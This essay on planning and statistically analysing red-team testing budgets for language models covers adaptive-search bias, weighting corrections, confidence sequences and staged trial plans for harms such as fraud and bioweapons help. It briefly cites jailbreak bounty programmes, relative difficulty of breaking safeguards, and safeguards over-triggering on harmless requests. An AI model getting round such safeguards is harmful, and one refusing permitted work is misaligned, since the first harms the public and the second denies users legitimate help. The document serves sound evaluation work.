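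The third objection, that ordinary trials may be unable to measure the most severe failures at all, remains even with floors and better weights. If the team has no more efficient testing method, the developer may do better to spend the money on protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The public version has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to the other. One drawback of such safeguards is that they can catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this sometimes happened with an earlier version, whose safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

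### What developers publish about their priorities

A developer's safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks, would be a natural place to find severity weights. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They expected each company to state the probability and severity of the largest risk it would accept. All 12 scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which requires a reserved share of the testing budget. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may use more precise figures internally.

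Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives some information about testing effort, but the units differ from one area to the next.

| Area | Published amount of testing |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards, Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests |
| Cyber safeguards, 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts |
| Cyber safeguards, Gray Swan | 24 code scenarios and 200 queries |
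| Influence operations | 160 conversations |
| Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Number of prompts per area not given |

The first three are outside firms that Anthropic worked with. Their more than 13,000 requests and prompts show a substantial effort on cyberattacks, but working out their share of the budget would require knowing what the other tests cost. Severity may not be the only reason for that effort. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests because the model's cyber capabilities had increased.

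Some of the missing conversation counts can be roughly estimated from the margins of error. Without a system prompt, the model responded appropriately in 60% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm (±14 points) and 84% of those about child safety (±6 points). If these are ordinary 95% intervals for independent conversations, they imply about 50 conversations on suicide and self-harm and about 140 on child safety. The two success rates can't be used to decide which area needs more testing, because Anthropic grades each area with a different rubric and warns against comparing scores across them.

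Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding failures, set priorities by choosing which failures to pay for. A programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks, for example, gives every other failure a weight of zero. Anthropic used an early programme to look for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later one, which invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safeguards Anthropic had not yet released.

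If a bounty covers several categories, the payments also have to reflect how hard each category's safeguards are to break. The UK AI Security Institute took about thirty times as long to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse as those against other harms. If a bounty paid ten times as much for the biological jailbreak, a researcher working at the same speed would still earn about three times as much per hour on the other harms.

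## Using one budget for both search and measurement

Most teams want a test to find failures for the developer to fix and to produce failure rates they can report. If they use the same trials for both, by running a search and dividing the failures by the number of trials, the rate can be badly wrong. There are three reasons for this, and they don't all push the rate in the same direction.

### Why search results are not rates

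The largest error in an estimated failure rate usually comes from the choice of prompts, because testers who find a request that gets past the model try more like it. Suppose the model fails on 1% of ordinary fraud requests, and the team finds one on which it fails 30% of the time. If the team spends 900 of its next 1,000 trials on variants with the same 30% failure rate and the rest on ordinary requests, it will record about 271 failures, a rate of 27%. More trials in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 1%.

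The second error comes from dropping categories that happen to yield few failures early on. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under many adaptive rules, the sample mean for every option is too low on average. The proof requires that better results from an option never make the rule less likely to choose it, and that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which other one it picks. Common bandit algorithms meet both conditions. A red team looking for failures treats a failure as the better result, so the bias makes categories look safer than they are.

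The smallest example has two categories, A and B, and three trials. Suppose the true failure rate is 50% in both. The team tests each category once, then gives the third trial to the one that produced a failure, or to A if the results match. The four possible results of the first two trials are equally likely.

| First two trials | Third trial | A's average measured rate | B's average measured rate |
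|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | A | 75% | 100% |
| Only A fails | A | 75% | 0% |
| Only B fails | B | 0% | 75% |
| Neither fails | A | 25% | 0% |
| Average | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Both averages should be 50%. When A fails by luck in the first trial, a second trial moves its measured rate back towards the true rate. But when only B fails, A gets no second trial, so its measured rate stays at zero.

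The same thing happens in larger tests. Suppose the true failure rate for fraud is 1%, and a team runs 100 fraud trials, drops the category if none fails, and otherwise runs 900 more and pools the results. The team drops fraud 37% of the time, and its estimate of the failure rate averages 0.67%.

Stopping at the first failure has the opposite effect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the measured rate, one failure divided by the number of trials, then averages

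p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

For fraud, the estimates average 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. For bioweapons help, they average about nine times the true rate, because the exaggeration grows as failures become rarer. If the team runs many such searches, part of the remedy is to divide the total number of failures by the total number of trials instead of averaging the separate rates. The result comes close to the true rate.

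One formula covers both the second and third errors. If N is the number of trials a category ends up with and p̂ is its measured rate,

average error = −Cov(p̂, N) / E[N],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of p̂ tend to go with high values of N. A rule that rewards failures with more trials makes the covariance positive, so the measured rate is too low on average. A rule that stops at a failure makes it negative, so the rate is too high.

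Shin and colleagues call the earlier result misleading for practitioners because it covers only an option chosen in advance and examined at a fixed time. Analysts often pick the option that did best and let the results influence when they examine it, and both choices push the estimate up. A red team that reports its worst category at the end of a search therefore can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

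### Evidence from software testing

Many automated software testing tools work like an adaptive red team. They keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and use them to generate more. Böhme (2018) found that, despite this adaptation, estimates of what remained undiscovered became more accurate as testing went on.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when testing is adaptive. If a tester stops once the estimate falls below the allowed risk, actually reaching that level may take a test orders of magnitude longer. The estimators assume that the chance of finding a particular error stays constant, but it rises as the fuzzing tool learns which inputs are promising. Red teams also improve as they go, so several early hours without a failure are weak evidence about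 later ones.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an error in the other direction. The Good–Turing estimate counts everything seen exactly once, but a single test can reveal many new things. In the paper's example, the hundredth test enters an unexplored part of a program and the estimated chance of a discovery jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Counting the tests that contain something seen only once, instead of the things themselves, gives 0.03. On eight real programs, an estimator built on this idea had a fifth of the median error.

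A red team that tests long conversations should make the same correction, because one conversation may contain several new kinds of failure. But the correction doesn't remove the bias from adaptive search, and the two errors may not cancel out. Neither study tested language models, and the size of either error is unknown for them.

### A separate measurement sample

The most reliable way to avoid this bias is to estimate rates only from random trials that don't steer the search. Nie and colleagues tested a version in which each trial that guides the next choice is repeated, and only the repeats count towards the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. In runs of 8 to 40 trials, the mean squared error was only 1% to 35% higher than with the ordinary biased average, because removing the bias made up for much of the lost data.

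A pilot that decides the size of the next stage causes a milder form of the problem. Choi and colleagues avoid it when the test set is a fixed list of N prompts. If m randomly chosen pilot prompts produce X failures, and a random sample of the rest has a failure rate of r, their estimate is

[X + (N − m) × r] / N.

Suppose 100 pilot prompts from a list of 1,000 produce no failures, and a sample of 100 from the remaining 900 produces two. The pilot results count only for the 100 prompts tested, so the estimated failure rate for the whole list is 900 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1.8%. Simply pooling the two sets of results would give 2 / 200, or 1%.

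Red teams usually draw from an almost unlimited supply of prompts, so N is huge and this formula gives the pilot almost no weight. A team can still use its pilot by deciding beforehand how much each stage will count, say one-third for the pilot and two-thirds for the second stage. The weighted average is then unbiased no matter how the pilot changes the second stage, as long as every category gets at least one trial in the second stage.

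### Weighting by selection probability

If the team records how likely its rule was to make each choice, it can also correct adaptive trials afterwards. Let q_t be the probability, given the results so far, that the rule picks category h for trial t, and let y_t be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The inverse-probability estimate is

p̂_h = (1/n) × Σ y_t / q_t,

where n counts the trials in all categories and the sum covers only those in category h. It works like importance sampling, since a failure counts for more if the rule was unlikely to look there.

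Suppose a team divides 1,000 trials between harassment and fraud. For the first 500, each category has a 50% chance of selection. The rule then favours harassment, and fraud's chance falls to 10%. If the team sees three fraud failures in the first half and one in the second, the estimate is

(3 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 1.6%.

Now suppose fraud's chance of being selected had fallen to 1% in the second half. The team would run about five fraud trials there, and 95% of the time none would fail. Its estimate would then rest on the first half alone and average about 0.5%, half the true rate. Otherwise, each failure in the second half would count as 100 and add ten percentage points to the estimate. The estimate would be right on average but almost never close to the true rate. If the probability fell to zero, as it does when a rule drops a category, the estimate would be wrong even on average.

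In experiments by Nie and colleagues, inverse-probability weighting had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the ordinary average. A team can limit this error by choosing categories at random a fixed share of the time. If one choice in five is random among four categories, each category always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so no failure counts more than 20 times.

Hsu and Shekhar's *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses records from earlier models to predict how a new model will do on each question, and reweights only the difference between the prediction and the result. Their analysis shows that uneven selection probabilities still slow progress, and in some of their experiments uniform sampling beat the adaptive rules. Predictions would help even less with rare harms. If a prompt has a predicted failure rate of 0.1%, a failure, scored as 1,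 differs from the prediction by 0.999, so nearly its full value still needs reweighting.

Weighting also requires knowing how likely each test was to be selected. Ecologists have a correction for searching more intensively near earlier finds, and Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests developing similar corrections for automated testing. A program can log its selection probabilities, but an expert who follows a hunch can't say how likely that hunch was.

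### Intervals for a team that keeps checking

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the team chose the number of trials in advance. If the team calculates an interval at ten evenly spaced points during a long test, the chance that at least one misses the true rate is about 19%. A team that stops when the interval looks good will too often stop at one that misses the true rate.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however long the test lasts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one, which spreads the permitted error δ over all possible stopping points. After n trials, the interval extends on either side of the measured rate by

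√(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)), where δ_n = 6δ / (π² × n²).

With δ = 5%, a confidence interval that allows repeated looks at the data has a half-width of 6.3 percentage points after 2,500 trials, compared with 2.7 for the equivalent interval that allows only one look. Both are far too wide to estimate the rates of rare failures.

A method that accounts for rarity does much better. Hsu and Shekhar keep a running score for every candidate rate and reject a candidate when its score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. Suppose a team is testing a limit of 1 in 1,000 and expects a true rate of about 1 in 10,000. The score for the limit starts at 1. Each trial without a failure multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or one-tenth.

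If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A model that never fails reaches 20 after 3,327 trials, 11% more than the 2,995 failure-free trials needed when the number is fixed in advance. But the team can check the score after every trial, and can continue the test after one failure by running about 2,560 more trials.

These guarantees hold for every number of trials at once, so they still hold when a rule drops a category early. They require random draws from the category, so they don't hold for a sample of prompts chosen because they work. Kher and colleagues use a Bayesian method, in which the probability distribution over a failure rate stays valid however earlier results guided the testing. This method also needs no correction, but when no failures appear, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

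### What search and measurement can share

A search can improve the measurement even if the failures it finds are left out of the estimate. Suppose it reveals that most fraud failures involve fake invoices, and usage logs show that invoices make up 10% of fraud-related requests. The team can split fraud into two strata, invoices and everything else, and draw new random trials from each. If invoice requests fail 8% of the time and the rest about 0.2%, using Neyman allocation to divide the trials roughly halves the variance of the fraud estimate compared with the same number of unstratified trials. The 10% has to come from the logs because invoice requests are far more common in the search than in actual use.

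Including failures found by search in the estimate would distort it. If 1,490 random fraud trials produce 15 failures and 600 search trials produce 120, the failure rate from the random trials is 1%. Pooling both sets gives 6.5%, which isn't the failure rate for ordinary requests or for the search.

Failures from a search can also help the team build a better proposal distribution for importance sampling. A bandit algorithm can then choose between the new proposal and ordinary sampling. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld et al., 2014) shows that the error of such a combination can approach that of the best single method, provided every method is unbiased. A proposal that misses one kind of failure gives a biased estimate but may have the smallest variance, in which case the algorithm would favour it.

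Testers can freely use failures from the measurement sample to search for similar ones. But the developer should not train the model on prompts from that sample and then use them to measure it again, because the second failure rate would show only how well the model had learned those prompts.

### A staged plan for 10,000 trials

The plan below illustrates one way to divide the budget in the four-category example. A team could reasonably move several hundred trials between stages.

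| Stage | Harassment | Fraud | Cyberattack help | Bioweapons help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random pilot | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 2. Category floors | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 3. Adaptive measurement | 90 | 990 | 920 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4. Severity-weighted search | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 5. Reserve | – | – | – | – | 1,500 |

The pilot gives each category 300 trials because the team doesn't yet know the failure rates, and an even split was the only allocation within a factor of three of the best for both the overall failure rate and expected harm. Three hundred trials are also enough to catch a badly broken safeguard.

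The second stage brings every category to 500 random trials, whatever the pilot shows. In the earlier calculations, a minimum of that size greatly reduced the loss from a wrong severity weight. It also prevents the team from abandoning a category because the pilot found nothing.

The third stage adds half a failure and half a non-failure to each category's results, then divides its trials by the severity-weighted Neyman rule. The numbers in the table assume that the estimated rates are close to the true ones. No category may receive more than 1,000 trials in this stage. Without that cap, if 500 bioweapons trials had produced no failures, the rule would assign about 2,260 of the 3,000 trials to bioweapons, mainly because of the added half failure. Even those trials couldn't show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

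TS-Neyman could update the allocation after every trial, but setting it once, after stage 2, keeps the estimate simple. The team decides in advance how much weight to give the first 500 results and the later ones. For fraud, the planned trial counts give weights of 500/1,490 and 990/1,490.

The team puts most of the search into the two severe categories, because the random trials will already have found plenty of harassment and fraud failures. It sets these shares by hand, since bandit algorithms have almost nothing to learn from when failures are this rare. Within a category, the team can reward new kinds of failure so that testers don't collect repeats.

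The team sets aside a reserve at the start to test for harms that nobody listed. It can also use the reserve for retests. If the developer fixes the fraud failures, the rate from stage 3 no longer applies, and 1,000 new random fraud trials would give a rough estimate for the updated model.

Sharing the budget makes the measurement less precise. The 5,000 random trials estimate total expected harm with a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.017 if all 10,000 trials had gone to measuring it. Halving the number of trials would by itself raise the error to 0.024, and the cap on bioweapons trials accounts for the rest. The 1,500 random bioweapons trials have an 86% chance of finding no failures. Even if the search does no better than random draws, the first four stages find failures in about 3.2 categories on average, compared with a maximum of 3.41 for the full budget, and a skilled search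 should do better.

### How the split changes with the purpose

| Purpose | Pilot and floors | Further measurement | Search | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan above | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| First release | 2,800 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| Small update | 1,200 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| Regulator's audit | 1,200 | 7,700 | 500 | 600 |

For a first release, the team has no past scores, so it runs 700 random trials in every category before adapting. It also keeps a larger reserve, because users are more likely to find uses nobody planned for.

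After a small update, the team already has results from the previous version and mainly needs to find out what has changed. It might run the same 2,000 fraud prompts on both versions, which uses 4,000 trials. This comparison would detect a doubling of the fraud rate from 1% to 2% about three times in four, but it would usually miss smaller changes. The team also searches again in categories that were weak before, mostly with new prompts.

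A regulator wants to know whether the model meets a limit, so it uses nearly all the trials for that check. Suppose the limit for cyberattack help is a failure rate of 1 in 500. The regulator gives the category 8,000 trials, including the 300 from the pilot, and fixes that number before seeing any results. It can then allow up to nine failures and keep the chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit below 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 72% of the time.

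The regulator draws the prompts itself and keeps them from the developer until the audit is over. Failures found in its small search don't count toward the measured rate, but a serious one may still be a reason to withhold approval. The reserve pays for second opinions on disputed responses, which matter a great deal when the tenth failure decides the result.
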